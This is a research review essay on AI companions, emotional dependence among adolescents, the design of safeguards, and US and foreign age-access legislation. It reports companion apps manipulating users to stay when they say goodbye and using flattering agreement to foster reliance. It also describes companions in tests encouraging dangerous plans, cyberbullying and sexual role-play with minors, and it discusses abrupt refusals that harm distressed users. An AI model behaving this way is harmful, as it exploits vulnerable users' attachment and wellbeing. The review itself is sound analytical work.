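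The sense of being understood grew over the three weeks but declined in the British trial, where it fell fastest with the warmest versions. The two trials used different questions, which may explain the contrast. Another possible explanation is that repeated claims of affection become stale but repeated agreement doesn't, because each new problem gives the AI something new to agree with.

In the last experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. So agreement made an AI more attractive and changed whom people would turn to. The results show how dependence might begin, but not that it did, because Ibrahim and colleagues did not test whether anyone found it hard to stop.

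### Heavy users, word games and two weeks without AI

Three other trials studied this question in different ways. In one, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 people with an average age of 40 used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The questionnaire on dependence was closer to the definition of emotional dependence than most, since it covered needing the chatbot and feeling distress when apart from it. A separate questionnaire covered compulsive use and its consequences. After the first week, the average dependence score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, so most people reported very little.

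In the trial's best-known result, people who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable than lighter users, even after the researchers adjusted for differences at the start. The trial can't show whether heavy use caused this, because Fang and colleagues did not assign anyone to heavy use. A participant whose relationship broke down in the second week, for example, might have talked to ChatGPT more because she was lonely. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so changes that affected everyone could have come from the season or the holidays.

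The researchers did randomly assign the kind of conversation and whether it took place in text or by voice, and the results fit poorly with the idea that comfortable conversation causes dependence. People who discussed personal matters were slightly less dependent than those who could talk about anything. Among heavy users, dependence rose more steeply for those given impersonal topics, such as how historical events shaped technology. An emotionally engaging voice led to less dependence than plain text after the researchers adjusted for time spent. However, people talked to the engaging voice for longer (6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text), and longer use was associated with more dependence, so the adjustment may have removed part of the voice's effect on dependence.

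*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* compared adults who chatted with Replika for at least 10 minutes a day with adults who played word games, which involved no conversation. Over three weeks, chatting had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Participants with more signs of psychological vulnerability did not report a greater impact on their social lives than the rest.

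Four weeks later, 22% of the chatbot group who answered a follow-up survey said they had continued after the trial, compared with 62% of the word-game group. This is useful evidence against the idea that anyone who tries a companion becomes dependent on it. But the participants had not sought out a companion, and the researchers had paid them to use one. Dependence may also affect only a small minority of users, as problem gambling does among people who buy lottery tickets.

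In the most recent trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked more than 30 services. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and met more people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after they could use AI again. Their general mood and wellbeing did not change significantly.

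Comforting conversation can't explain much of this, because only 3.2% of the conversations that participants shared were about relationships or personal reflection, and 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Some described asking relatives for recipes, or colleagues for ideas, when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. In the example of the outage, they are closest to the boy with the history essay, who might have asked a classmate for help because his essay was late.

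The participants knew whether they had given up AI for one day or fourteen, and may have expected to feel better. Also, 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group. Still, the trial suggests that an AI can displace human company even when people don't treat it as a friend.

### Why the trials disagree

These results are easier to reconcile than they seem, because the trials made different comparisons. Kirk and colleagues compared warm AI with cold AI, so their trial could measure the effect of warmth but was poorly suited to measuring the effect of using chatbots at all. If daily conversation with any chatbot made people 2 points lonelier and warmth made no difference, both groups would be 2 points lonelier and the comparison would show no effect. A trial that took chatbots away could detect the full 2 points.

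Starting a habit also differs from stopping one. The Replika trial added 10 minutes of conversation for people who mostly hadn't wanted it, whereas Zhao and colleagues removed an established daily habit. The benefit was greater for people who had held an account longer, but it didn't depend on how many minutes they spent on it each day.

The Replika trial was also small, with about 78 people in each group completing it. A trial of that size has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is nearly half a standard deviation or larger. Ibrahim and colleagues found a drop in social satisfaction of a fifth of a standard deviation, and the fall in loneliness after people gave up AI was about a tenth, so a trial that small would probably have missed both.

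The trials show that warmth and agreement can make adults more attached to an AI and more willing to turn to it, but none shows that comfort makes people emotionally dependent in the full sense. The trials lasted a month at most, which is probably too short for someone to lose other ways of coping, and none was designed to study minors.

### What is known about young people

It would be unethical to try to make children dependent on a companion, so the evidence comes from what children say and how they change. The most vivid accounts are in the 3,930 Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed. One user described giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people while using a companion almost every day. Another had a panic attack on waking up to find the site unavailable. A third wanted the old version of a familiar character back, with its emojis and excited punctuation, which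 sounds more like attachment than dependence.

The researchers placed 844 of the posts, more than a fifth, under a theme about emotional dependence and its effects on relationships and wellbeing. This share can't be used to estimate how many young users are dependent, because the researchers had searched for posts about attachment and overuse, and teenagers who use a companion casually have little reason to post. The posts do show that some people who appear to be teenagers describe loss of control and damage to their lives, and that a definition of dependence based on those two things matches real experience.

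Gallup's 2026 study, which Gault described, surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, so it included many young adults. A third had used AI as a companion, and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Most companion users therefore had such a friendship, since even if everyone without one had used a companion, they would make up only about a fifth of users. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but a survey taken at one time can't show whether AI friendship made young people lonelier or lonelier young people looked for it.

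Following the same people over time can help with that. Huang and colleagues questioned 3,843 Chinese adolescents on two occasions, and both Diel and colleagues and Nagata and colleagues discuss the results. In simplified form, such a study estimates two equations:

later dependence = a × earlier dependence + b × earlier distress

later distress = c × earlier distress + d × earlier dependence

The terms with a and c account for people's tendency to stay as they are. A positive b means that distressed adolescents become more dependent than their earlier dependence would predict, and a positive d means that dependent adolescents become more distressed. Huang and colleagues found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, partly because distressed adolescents used it to escape, but that dependence did not predict worse mental health.

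This result is evidence against the claim that dependence on AI is making teenagers depressed, but much weaker evidence against the claim that comfort causes dependence. A distressed boy who wants to escape will presumably choose something that comforts him, so he could start using a companion because he is distressed and keep using it because it comforts him. The study didn't compare more and less comforting companions. It also measured dependence with an adapted smartphone-addiction scale, which could have counted the boy with the pirate stories as dependent. With only two measurements, the study could also have missed harm that develops slowly, or a third factor, such as trouble at home, that affects both distress and dependence.

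Trouble at home is a plausible cause of dependence. In *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, adolescents who reported more emotional abuse also reported more anxiety and greater dependence on AI. Anxiety accounted for only a small part of the link between abuse and dependence. A child whose parents belittle him may turn to AI because it never will. The researchers present this as an interpretation, not a finding, because they measured everything at the same time and didn't ask about loneliness or the reasons for using AI.

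If distress usually comes first, children who already have a problem to escape from are the most likely to become dependent, and taking away the companion would leave that problem in place. Nagata and colleagues suspect that distress leads to dependence, which then makes existing difficulties worse. They note that most studies of adolescents can't test this because researchers question each person only once.

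### Staying without enjoying it

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* that a companion that annoys people can keep them talking, at least for a few minutes. This suggests that something other than comfort can hold them.

They first examined how six popular companion apps respond when a user wants to leave. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion before sending a scripted goodbye. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative. They made the user feel guilty, hinted at something exciting still to come, or ignored the goodbye. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Chai's low rate is surprising because its developers had openly trained their chatbots to keep conversations going. The sixth app, Flourish,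 which focuses on wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion can function without them.

The researchers then tested the effect on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could leave at once or keep chatting for up to 10 minutes.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Average number of messages sent |
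|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Says that it needs the user and exists only for them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the polite one, and enjoyment did not explain the difference. The hint kept people by making them curious, and anger helped to explain why people sent more messages after each of the five manipulative replies. Many wrote back to object, and about three-quarters of those whose messages the researchers examined repeated that they wanted to leave. Others stayed polite, including one who told the companion it had been "more than enough" when it asked whether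 it mattered at all.

Talking for an extra minute is far from being dependent, and an angry user may never come back. The participants were also adults who had used the companion for only 15 minutes. This may be why guilt didn't explain any of the effect, since people seldom feel responsible for someone they have just met. A teenager who has talked to the same character every night for months could react quite differently, like the Reddit user who felt guilty about pursuing someone at school.

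*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* offers an explanation for such cases. People want comfort when they are upset, and they want to give it when someone else is. A companion that acts hurt when a girl says goodnight appeals to her wish to look after it. If she leaves, she loses a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone in need. The paper suggests that adolescents may be especially susceptible because their sensitivity to other people develops faster than their impulse control. It also predicts that feeling responsible for a companion will draw people away from human relationships, even after accounting for differences in attachment. Researchers have not yet tested this prediction.

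A companion can keep someone in a conversation without comforting them, and current evidence suggests that comfort alone does not make most people dependent. Comfort probably matters most for a child who is already unhappy and finds little comfort elsewhere. Even for that child, a warm companion that ends the conversation when she says goodbye may be safer than a colder one that prolongs it. Testing this would require a trial that varied a companion's warmth and its response to goodbyes independently, then checked months later which users could still do without the companion.

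## When reminders, breaks and limits cause discomfort

Safeguards against dependence usually have to interrupt something the user enjoys. A notice breaks into the conversation, a timer ends it, or the companion declines to act as a romantic partner. Some discomfort is expected, and a child who is annoyed when the app tells him to go to bed may still benefit. But the same interruption can come when a child is very upset. Researchers have rarely measured which of these cases is more common.

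### The case for repeated reminders

The simplest safeguard is a notice that the companion is an AI, which New York and California now require companies to repeat. Its supporters reason that because a companion talks like a person, users start responding to it as one during a long conversation. They expect the notice to remind users that nobody is waiting for an answer, so that users give less weight to lines such as "I missed you" and find it easier to leave. They also expect notices repeated over months to keep users less attached to the companion.

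The argument can hold even if users already know the facts. A boy who cries at a film knows that the actors are fine, but his feelings still subside when the lights come up. Some users also lose track of the facts. *The Rise of AI Companions* quotes one person whose attachment had reached a "borderline delusional level", with characters seeming more real and sentient than intended.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* provides some indirect support for this reasoning. Participants who saw Replika as more human reported larger social effects, so a notice that made a companion seem less human might shrink those effects, including any good ones. But the researchers didn't control how human the chatbot seemed to each person, so something else may explain the link.

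The evidence from children is more direct. The adolescents studied by Kim and colleagues felt less close to the chatbot that said it had no feelings, even after the researchers adjusted for companion-app use and for diagnoses of depression, anxiety or autism. However, that chatbot mentioned its nature in a supportive reply to somebody else. A banner in the middle of a child's own conversation could have a different effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that chatbots periodically break character to remind users what they are, but acknowledges that such measures still need testing.

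### Users who already know

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, made the best-known case against repeated reminders in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. Theirs is an opinion paper, not an experiment. As University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes it, the argument makes three claims:

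1. People in relationships with chatbots already know that they aren't human, and become attached anyway.
2. People confide in chatbots partly because software won't judge or tease them. A reminder could therefore encourage them to disclose more, and disclosure deepens attachment.
3. Users who get support from a chatbot are often saddened that it isn't human, so a reminder can make an isolated person feel more alone.

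Later evidence supports the part of the first claim about what users already know. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people discussed policy with a chatbot. Of the 509 who saw no AI label, 98% knew that they had talked to an AI. Nearly 30% of the 509 remembered seeing a label that wasn't there, perhaps because such labels are now familiar. Telling people that the chatbot was meant to persuade them did reduce its influence, so a notice may work better when it tells people something new. For a companion, that could be a statement that its maker earns more when users stay longer. But new information isn't always enough, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that warning people about a chatbot's flattery hardly weakened the flattery's effect.

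The second claim is the weakest. A researcher interviewed by PsyPost reported that people opened up more, and felt more comforted, when a chatbot had a human name and was introduced as human, even if they suspected it was a bot. The effects were modest, but they count against the claim. A teenager may choose software over a classmate because software won't gossip, and then confide most in the software that sounds most like a classmate. In that case, a reminder would reduce disclosure.

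Personal accounts support the third claim. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI", because it seemed there was no one else. Another person, quoted in *The Rise of AI Companions*, sometimes wanted to chat with a bot when feeling low, then remembered that it was fictitious and felt lonelier. These accounts show that it can hurt to remember that a companion isn't a real person, but both people seem to have reminded themselves, so the accounts don't show what an automatic notice would add.

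Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also raise a more serious possibility: telling users that they can't reach a companion in this reality might lead some to consider suicide. They cite a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot. A single case can't show that reminders have this effect, but it is a good reason not to send them on a timer regardless of what a child has just written.

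No experiment seems to have randomly assigned young users of AI companions to receive reminders or not and then measured their attachment and distress. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect reminders to do less harm in less emotional conversations, and they call for research on when to send reminders and when to pause them.

### Break prompts and session limits

A break prompt appears once a session passes a certain length and asks whether the user would like to stop. Users then have to decide whether to continue instead of doing so out of habit, and some leave. OpenAI added "gentle reminders during long sessions" to ChatGPT in August 2025, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025). The company judges success by return visits, so a prompt doesn't hurt that measure if the user leaves for dinner and comes back.

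Research on social media suggests that reminders and limits have mixed effects. The University of Mississippi's *Efforts to Reduce TikTok Screen Time Often Increase Usage* (2025) reports that TikTok's break reminders may increase use among people who are less sceptical of advertising, while more sceptical people largely ignored them. A stronger kind of reminder had better results in a randomized trial by Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues (2026), described in *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*. Users set their own time limits for the apps that troubled them, and a full-screen message urged them to stop when they reached one. A related paper, *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes*, reports that they spent less time on their most problematic apps, but their problematic use of social media didn't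 significantly improve. People can spend less time on an app and still find it just as hard to leave alone. The results also may not apply to a 13-year-old whose app imposes a limit, because these users chose their own.

Session length may be the wrong trigger. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, how often people turned to a chatbot and how their use changed over time seemed to be better signs of dependence than session length. A prompt that appears after an hour of continuous use would reach a boy who writes pirate stories for 90 minutes on a Saturday, but not a girl who spends an hour a day with her companion by opening the app for four minutes each of the 15 times she panics.

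A session limit goes further by ending the conversation, which frees time for sleep or for seeing people. The best evidence that freed time can go to people comes from a trial in which Zhao and colleagues blocked ChatGPT and similar services for two weeks. The gap in time spent socializing between the two-week group and the one-day group widened as the days passed, so a pause of an hour or an evening may be too short to change much. Even after two weeks, 42% of the written answers described little or no change in social life, and 9% described a worse or mixed one. Two weeks later, the two-week group reported using AI less than the one-day group did, but the logs that some participants shared showed no significant difference.

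A much larger trial strengthens the case for limiting personal conversations in particular. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an experiment with 12,365 French adults, half of whom had personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days. They found the conversations pleasant, but compared with the other half, they became lonelier and less satisfied with life, ate more meals alone, and spent less time with friends and family. This trial was large enough to detect modest effects that the Replika trial could have missed, but neither shows what happens when an app cuts off a teenager who is already attached, who might call a friend or lie awake until the limit resets at midnight.

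### Switching off memory and refusing romance

A company could also try to weaken attachment by switching off a companion's memory. Without stored facts, the companion can't ask how a user's audition went, and each conversation starts without any record of earlier ones. The assumption that memory strengthens attachment is plausible. Namvarpour and colleagues advise designers to recognize that remembering personal details and shared history can deepen emotional bonds. Switching off memory would also benefit privacy, because the company can't sell or leak data it hasn't stored.

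A companion without memory can't detect that a girl has been upset five nights in a row or remind her that her aunt helped last time. If a child already has a relationship with a character, its sudden loss of memory might feel like meeting a friend who no longer recognizes her. It would be kinder to limit memory before the relationship begins. A company could also keep a short list of people the child trusts and delete all other memories, though nobody seems to have tested whether that preserves the benefits of memory without the attachment.

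Refusing romance has a more certain effect, at least at first. A companion that won't act as a minor's partner doesn't lead the minor from flirting into sexual role-play, or make romantic promises that would be painful to lose. Researchers haven't tested whether refusal also weakens the teenager's attachment or encourages them to look for romance among people. A refusal can also feel like being turned down by a person.

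Adults' experiences of refusal suggest how much the wording matters. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people who used AI for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. On a scale where 4 is neutral and higher numbers are more helpful, respondents rated refusals slightly harmful in the short term (3.49) and about neutral in the long term (4.07). They were mostly judging cases from news stories and Reddit, where bad experiences are overrepresented. One user felt shame when a chatbot called a topic inappropriate. Another felt angry and sad, as if "losing a friend", but later decided that ChatGPT had been right to refer him for help.

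One therapist suggested responding to a user whose romantic request a chatbot had declined by first acknowledging how hard it was not to connect with the chatbot in the way they wanted. A user preferred Replika's approach of saying that it was still learning to talk about the topic. That spares the user's feelings, but it would be a poor way to refuse romance to a 14-year-old, because if the rule is permanent, the excuse is false and gives the child a reason to ask again.

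### Sending the user to other people

Redirection should work by replacing the companion's comfort with another person's. The companion suggests someone to contact, the user gets in touch, the contact helps, and the user needs the companion a little less. A randomized study of 296 first-semester university students supports the claim that contact helps. The study, described in UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, assigned students to text a randomly chosen peer every day for two weeks, chat with a supportive AI "friend", or write one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a peer became less lonely, and chatting with the AI reduced loneliness no more than journaling did.

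It is encouraging that a stranger was enough, but the researchers provided the stranger. A companion can only suggest contacting someone, and a lonely child may have nobody to text or may not dare to. Generic suggestions can also backfire. One of the people Tang and colleagues interviewed felt "infantilized" when a chatbot told him to see a doctor, which he knew he could do. The user who came to appreciate his referral said he lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. The same advice may not help a 15-year-old without money, transport or a parent she can tell.

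### What the October 2026 review found

Saha, Yu and Wang's *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026) reviews 100 empirical studies of AI and people under 18, published between 2019 and 2026, and identifies distress caused by safeguards as one of the harms. The evidence for this harm is thin and comes mostly from outside companion apps. In a study of social virtual reality, where children meet as avatars, experts and guardians predicted, without measuring children's distress, that mistaken, unexplained or overly harsh moderation could leave children humiliated or deeply upset. They were most concerned about punishment without explanation or support.

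Saha and colleagues' review found proposals for reflective check-ins, natural stopping points and encouragement to reconnect with people, but no study had tested any of them for long enough to show whether they reduced attachment or dependence. They warn that abrupt restrictions may push young users to other systems, and that restricting access does not address the loneliness behind much of the use. Across all kinds of AI, researchers had evaluated only 13 of the 52 protective measures in the review, and another 24 were only proposals. No study had tested a safeguard after children had had time to find ways around it.

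Saha and colleagues also doubt that telling children a companion is artificial is enough. Telling them doesn't make the companion less agreeable or stop it from pressing a child to stay. One child in the studies they reviewed understood that a chatbot was artificial, but was still sad that it showed empathy and couldn't truly return the child's feelings.

### A quarrel at night

Suppose a lonely 15-year-old has a row with his mother. At 12:50 a.m. he writes to his companion, "Mum says I've got no friends and she's right. You're the only one who gets me." He isn't in danger. Here are three invented replies.

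| Type of reply | Reply |
|---|---|
| Bare reminder | "Reminder: you are talking to an AI, not a person." |
| Warm reply with limits | "That's a horrible thing to hear, especially from your mum. I'm an AI, so I can listen, but I can't be a friend in the way a person can. You've mentioned that your cousin stays up late. Do you want to text him, or plan what to say to your mum tomorrow?" |
| Abrupt refusal | "I can't continue this conversation. Please contact a mental health professional." |

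The bare reminder is true, and the boy would hardly notice it on a Saturday afternoon. But here it follows "You're the only one who gets me", so he may take it to mean that nobody does. It also gives him nothing to do next.

The refusal treats an ordinary family quarrel as an emergency, then leaves him to deal with it alone. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, call the damage from such endings "abrupt refusal secondary harm". They offer the idea as a framework for research and haven't measured how often the harm occurs. A professional in the study by Tang and colleagues said that someone already feeling hopeless would likely think, "even the AI doesn't want to help me." The boy could also switch to an app with fewer safeguards.

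The warm reply roughly follows Ni and Yang's proposed sequence, in which the chatbot acknowledges the feeling, explains its limits without blaming the user, and offers a choice of next steps. It still causes some discomfort because he wanted to hear that the companion was his friend. Results from Kim and colleagues suggest that he might feel less close to the companion without finding it much less helpful. But some of Ni and Yang's sample wording would be a mistake with a lonely minor. Their sample chatbot talks about what is safe "for both of us" and looks forward to the user's return, which implies a partnership and invites him back.

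The warm reply can fail too. The cousin may be asleep, or the companion may have no memory of him and would have to ask whether there is anyone the boy could text. If the boy's mother had hit him, suggesting that he plan a talk with her would be dangerous. If he wrote that he was thinking of hurting himself, the companion should skip the gentle sequence, ask whether he is in immediate danger, and direct him to a crisis line or emergency services.

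### Discomfort that serves the user

These replies suggest judging a safeguard by what the company would have to measure to know that it had worked. For the bare reminder, the company could show compliance by counting how often the app displayed it, and its legal position would be the same whether the boy felt calmer, felt worse or never read it. Counting the warm replies sent would not show whether they helped. For that, the company would need to find out whether users contacted somebody, got some sleep, or came back the next night in the same state.

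Discomfort serves the user if it gives them information or an option they can use, and if a gentler version wouldn't work as well. It protects only the provider if the provider benefits fully whatever happens to the user. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) applies a similar idea to work with chatbots. Its designers counted friction as productive when it redirected a user's effort towards the task or their own reasoning, and rejected long lockouts partly because they could feel punitive.

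A user's immediate reaction isn't enough to judge a safeguard. The man who was angry at ChatGPT, for example, was later grateful. A safeguard also isn't worse because it benefits the provider. Refusing sexual role-play with a 14-year-old protects the company from a lawsuit, but it also protects the child, even if he is hurt and remains just as attached. He should still get an explanation that doesn't shame him.

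Whether a notice helps the user or only the provider can also depend on when it appears. Several people interviewed by Tang and colleagues wanted a chatbot to explain what it could and couldn't do before they confided in it. A girl opening a companion app for the first time could use that explanation to decide what to tell it. When the same notice appears for the hundredth time, during an argument about her parents' divorce, it tells her nothing new and only helps the company document its compliance.

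## Access rules that keep minors off companions

An access rule keeps children from starting conversations with a companion, so nobody has to work out how to word a reminder kindly or when a break would do more harm than good. But the rule also shuts out children who would have come to no harm, and it works only if the company can tell who is a child.

### The case for excluding everyone under 18

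The best-known case for a ban is Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025), which summarized risk assessments of Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and similar products. The testers worked with Brainstorm, a mental health innovation lab at Stanford School of Medicine. They tried to get the companions to give several kinds of harmful replies, including Character.AI with its teen safeguards on. They judged the products against Common Sense Media's principles for AI and rated companions "Unacceptable" for minors.

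The argument for keeping minors off companions starts with the harmful responses companions give. In tests described in Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions*, companions supported plans to drop out of school or leave home without preparation. When asked about revenge, one suggested cyberbullying and ways to turn people against the target. When a tester showed signs of serious mental illness and proposed something dangerous, the companion encouraged it. Testers also got graphic sexual role-play and instructions for obtaining drugs. Some companions hesitated before sexual role-play involving underage characters but engaged in it after very little prodding.

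These results show what companions could do in early 2025 when someone pushed them. Common Sense Media describes individual exchanges, not how often each kind of request succeeded. That would be a serious weakness in an estimate of how many children come to harm, but it matters less for a safety rule. A regulator can recall a teddy bear with loose eyes without first counting how many children have swallowed them. But a software company can fix its product overnight, so this part of the argument supports keeping children away only until it does.

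The next premise is that companions are built to create attachment and dependence, which adolescents are less able to resist. In testing, companions claimed to be real, to have feelings, and to eat and sleep. When testers said their friends were worried about how much they used a companion, the companion discouraged them from listening. Common Sense Media also cites its 2025 survey, in which a third of teenage users had taken a serious matter to a companion instead of a person, and 13- and 14-year-olds were more likely than older teenagers to trust a companion's advice. The testing is good evidence of manipulative behaviour, but dependence is harder to establish, since the trials with adults found attachment but little dependence. If 13-year-olds are more trusting than 17-year-olds, that is a reason to treat them differently, which a single limit at 18 does not do.

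The argument for a ban also depends on milder measures failing. Testers easily got around age gates and Character.AI's safeguards for teenagers. But a ban would rely on age gates too, which is why Common Sense Media also asks for age checks that do more than take the user's word.

Finally, Common Sense Media holds that the risks "far outweigh any potential benefits". The testing could not establish this, because testers looking for harmful replies don't measure benefits, such as whether a lonely 16-year-old slept better after a conversation. The claim is a judgment about how to act before the evidence is available. Nina Vasan, who directs Brainstorm, said that children should not use companions until there are stronger safeguards, but the formal recommendation has no such condition. A legislator who agrees with Vasan would let companies avoid a ban by making their products safer, while one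 who follows the recommendation would not.

### Banning the product, a function or a risk

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. It records bans on minors' access separately from age assurance requirements because a bill can contain either without the other.

Suppose a 15-year-old girl uses a companion app to play a detective in a long murder mystery, with an AI character as her partner. A full ban on companions for minors would end the game, even if all the character's replies were appropriate.

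A ban on certain functions might let the girl keep playing. New York's legislature passed such a bill, S 9051/A 10379, in June 2026. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) explains that operators would have to establish whether a user is a minor before offering certain features. Minors could not have features that simulate emotional relationships, use personal information to keep them engaged, mislead them about whether the chatbot is human, or promote self-harm, drugs or sexual activity. Vane could still question suspects but could not tell the girl he had missed her. The bill needed Governor Kathy Hochul's approval to become law, and *S 9051/A 10379* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, asked her to veto it. CCIA called the bill's definitions vague and subjective and argued that it should protect children under 13, not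 everyone under 18.

Connecticut's law, which takes effect in 2027, forbids a company to offer minors a companion if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion "is capable of" specified harmful interactions. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares it with 11 other state laws, most of which instead require reasonable measures to prevent certain outputs when the user is a minor. Connecticut's list of harmful interactions is longer than the other states' and includes offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions.

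If Vane's developer added a filter that stopped 999 of every 1,000 attempts to start sexual role-play, the company could argue in most of the other states that it had taken reasonable measures. In Connecticut, the one attempt that succeeded would suggest that Vane is capable of sexual role-play, and the company's own test results would make it hard to claim that nobody could have foreseen it. Careful testing would then increase a company's legal risk, unless regulators explain how rare or contrived a failure must be before it no longer counts against the company.

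Read literally, the test might exclude every companion built on a language model, since no developer can prove that such a model will never produce a given sentence. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised this problem when he vetoed a bill in October 2025. The bill would have kept chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure that the chatbots would not engage in sexual conversation or encourage self-harm. According to Newsday, he feared that it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban". But "reasonably foreseeable" is weaker than "ensure", and a court could read it as excluding failures that only an expert could provoke after days of trying. Companies could also build narrower companions. If a writer had scripted all of Vane's lines and the model only chose among them, the company could check everything he could say.

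### The GUARD Act and limits abroad

The leading federal proposal for a full ban is the GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced in October 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026. According to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), a release from his office, it would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor professionals. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them to harm themselves or commit violence. Medill (2026), a student news service in Washington, reported that every chatbot would also have to verify its users' ages.

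The bill has unusually broad support. Its official record, under the full title *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), lists 19 senators from both parties alongside Hawley. More than 400 parents wrote to the committee in favour of it, according to Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill. The group also notes that states could still pass their own protections. The bill went onto the Senate's calendar on May 11, which makes it eligible for a floor vote. The legislation tracker Bill Sponsor showed no vote at that point, and none seems to have followed. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

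It also faces competing bills. In August 2026, another Senate committee advanced four bills on addictive design and chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* predicted that they would clash with a package the House had already passed, which several senators considered "toothless".

Abroad, several governments and parliaments have chosen a lower age or left the decision to parents. In a non-binding resolution in November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, social media and video platforms, with access from 13 if parents consent. In September 2025, Italy passed a law requiring parental consent before a child under 14 uses AI. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed requiring a guardian's consent before minors use AI for emotional companionship. Australia's rules restrict sexually explicit chat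 for users under 18, but not the whole product.

Italy has also used privacy law to restrict access. In 2023 its data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app did not check ages, and in 2025 it fined the developer €5 million. Requiring parental consent may keep out fewer children than legislators expect, because many parents in the experiment by Kim and colleagues were happy with a chatbot that claimed to care.

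### How a company finds out a user's age

All of these rules require age assurance, which means establishing or estimating a user's age, for example when a 15-year-old tries to open an account with a companion reserved for adults.

The app may simply ask for the user's date of birth. This self-declaration costs the company almost nothing and reveals little about the user, but a minor can get past it by lying.

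A companion app can get a user's age bracket from the phone's operating system instead of asking the user. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025 and which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires operating systems to collect the user's age or date of birth during account setup on a device. The system then sends apps one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 and 17, or 18 and over. If a parent enters the correct age for a 14-year-old, the app receives the 13 to 15 bracket, but not the child's birthday or name. A company could use the brackets to exclude users under 16 while giving 16- and 17-year-olds a restricted version.

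The law also treats an app developer that receives the signal as knowing the user's age range, so an operator could no longer avoid its duties to minors under SB 243 by not learning their ages. But the signal is only as accurate as the age someone entered. Nobody has to show a document, so the boy can claim to be 30 if he sets up the phone himself, and his father's old tablet is already set up for a 46-year-old. He might also bypass the system, which is designed around apps, by opening the companion's website in a browser.

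A company that doesn't want to rely on users' stated ages can estimate their ages from their faces. The user looks into a camera, and software compares his features with patterns learned from photographs of people of known ages. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested such software on visa photographs, and a good system was wrong by about three years on average. The table shows the share of people the software would accept as adults if the company set the threshold at an estimated age of 18 or, for safety, 21. The figures are based on errors of roughly that size, assumed to follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of four years.

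| True age | Accepted with a threshold of 18 | Accepted with a threshold of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 31% | 11% |
| 20 | 69% | 40% |
| 25 | 96% | 84% |

Raising the threshold for a face scan keeps out about two-thirds of the 16-year-olds who would otherwise have got in, but it also turns away most 20-year-olds and about one in six 25-year-olds. Face scans are therefore good at telling 12-year-olds from 30-year-olds but poor at telling 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds. A minor could still get past the scan by asking an older sibling to look into the camera.

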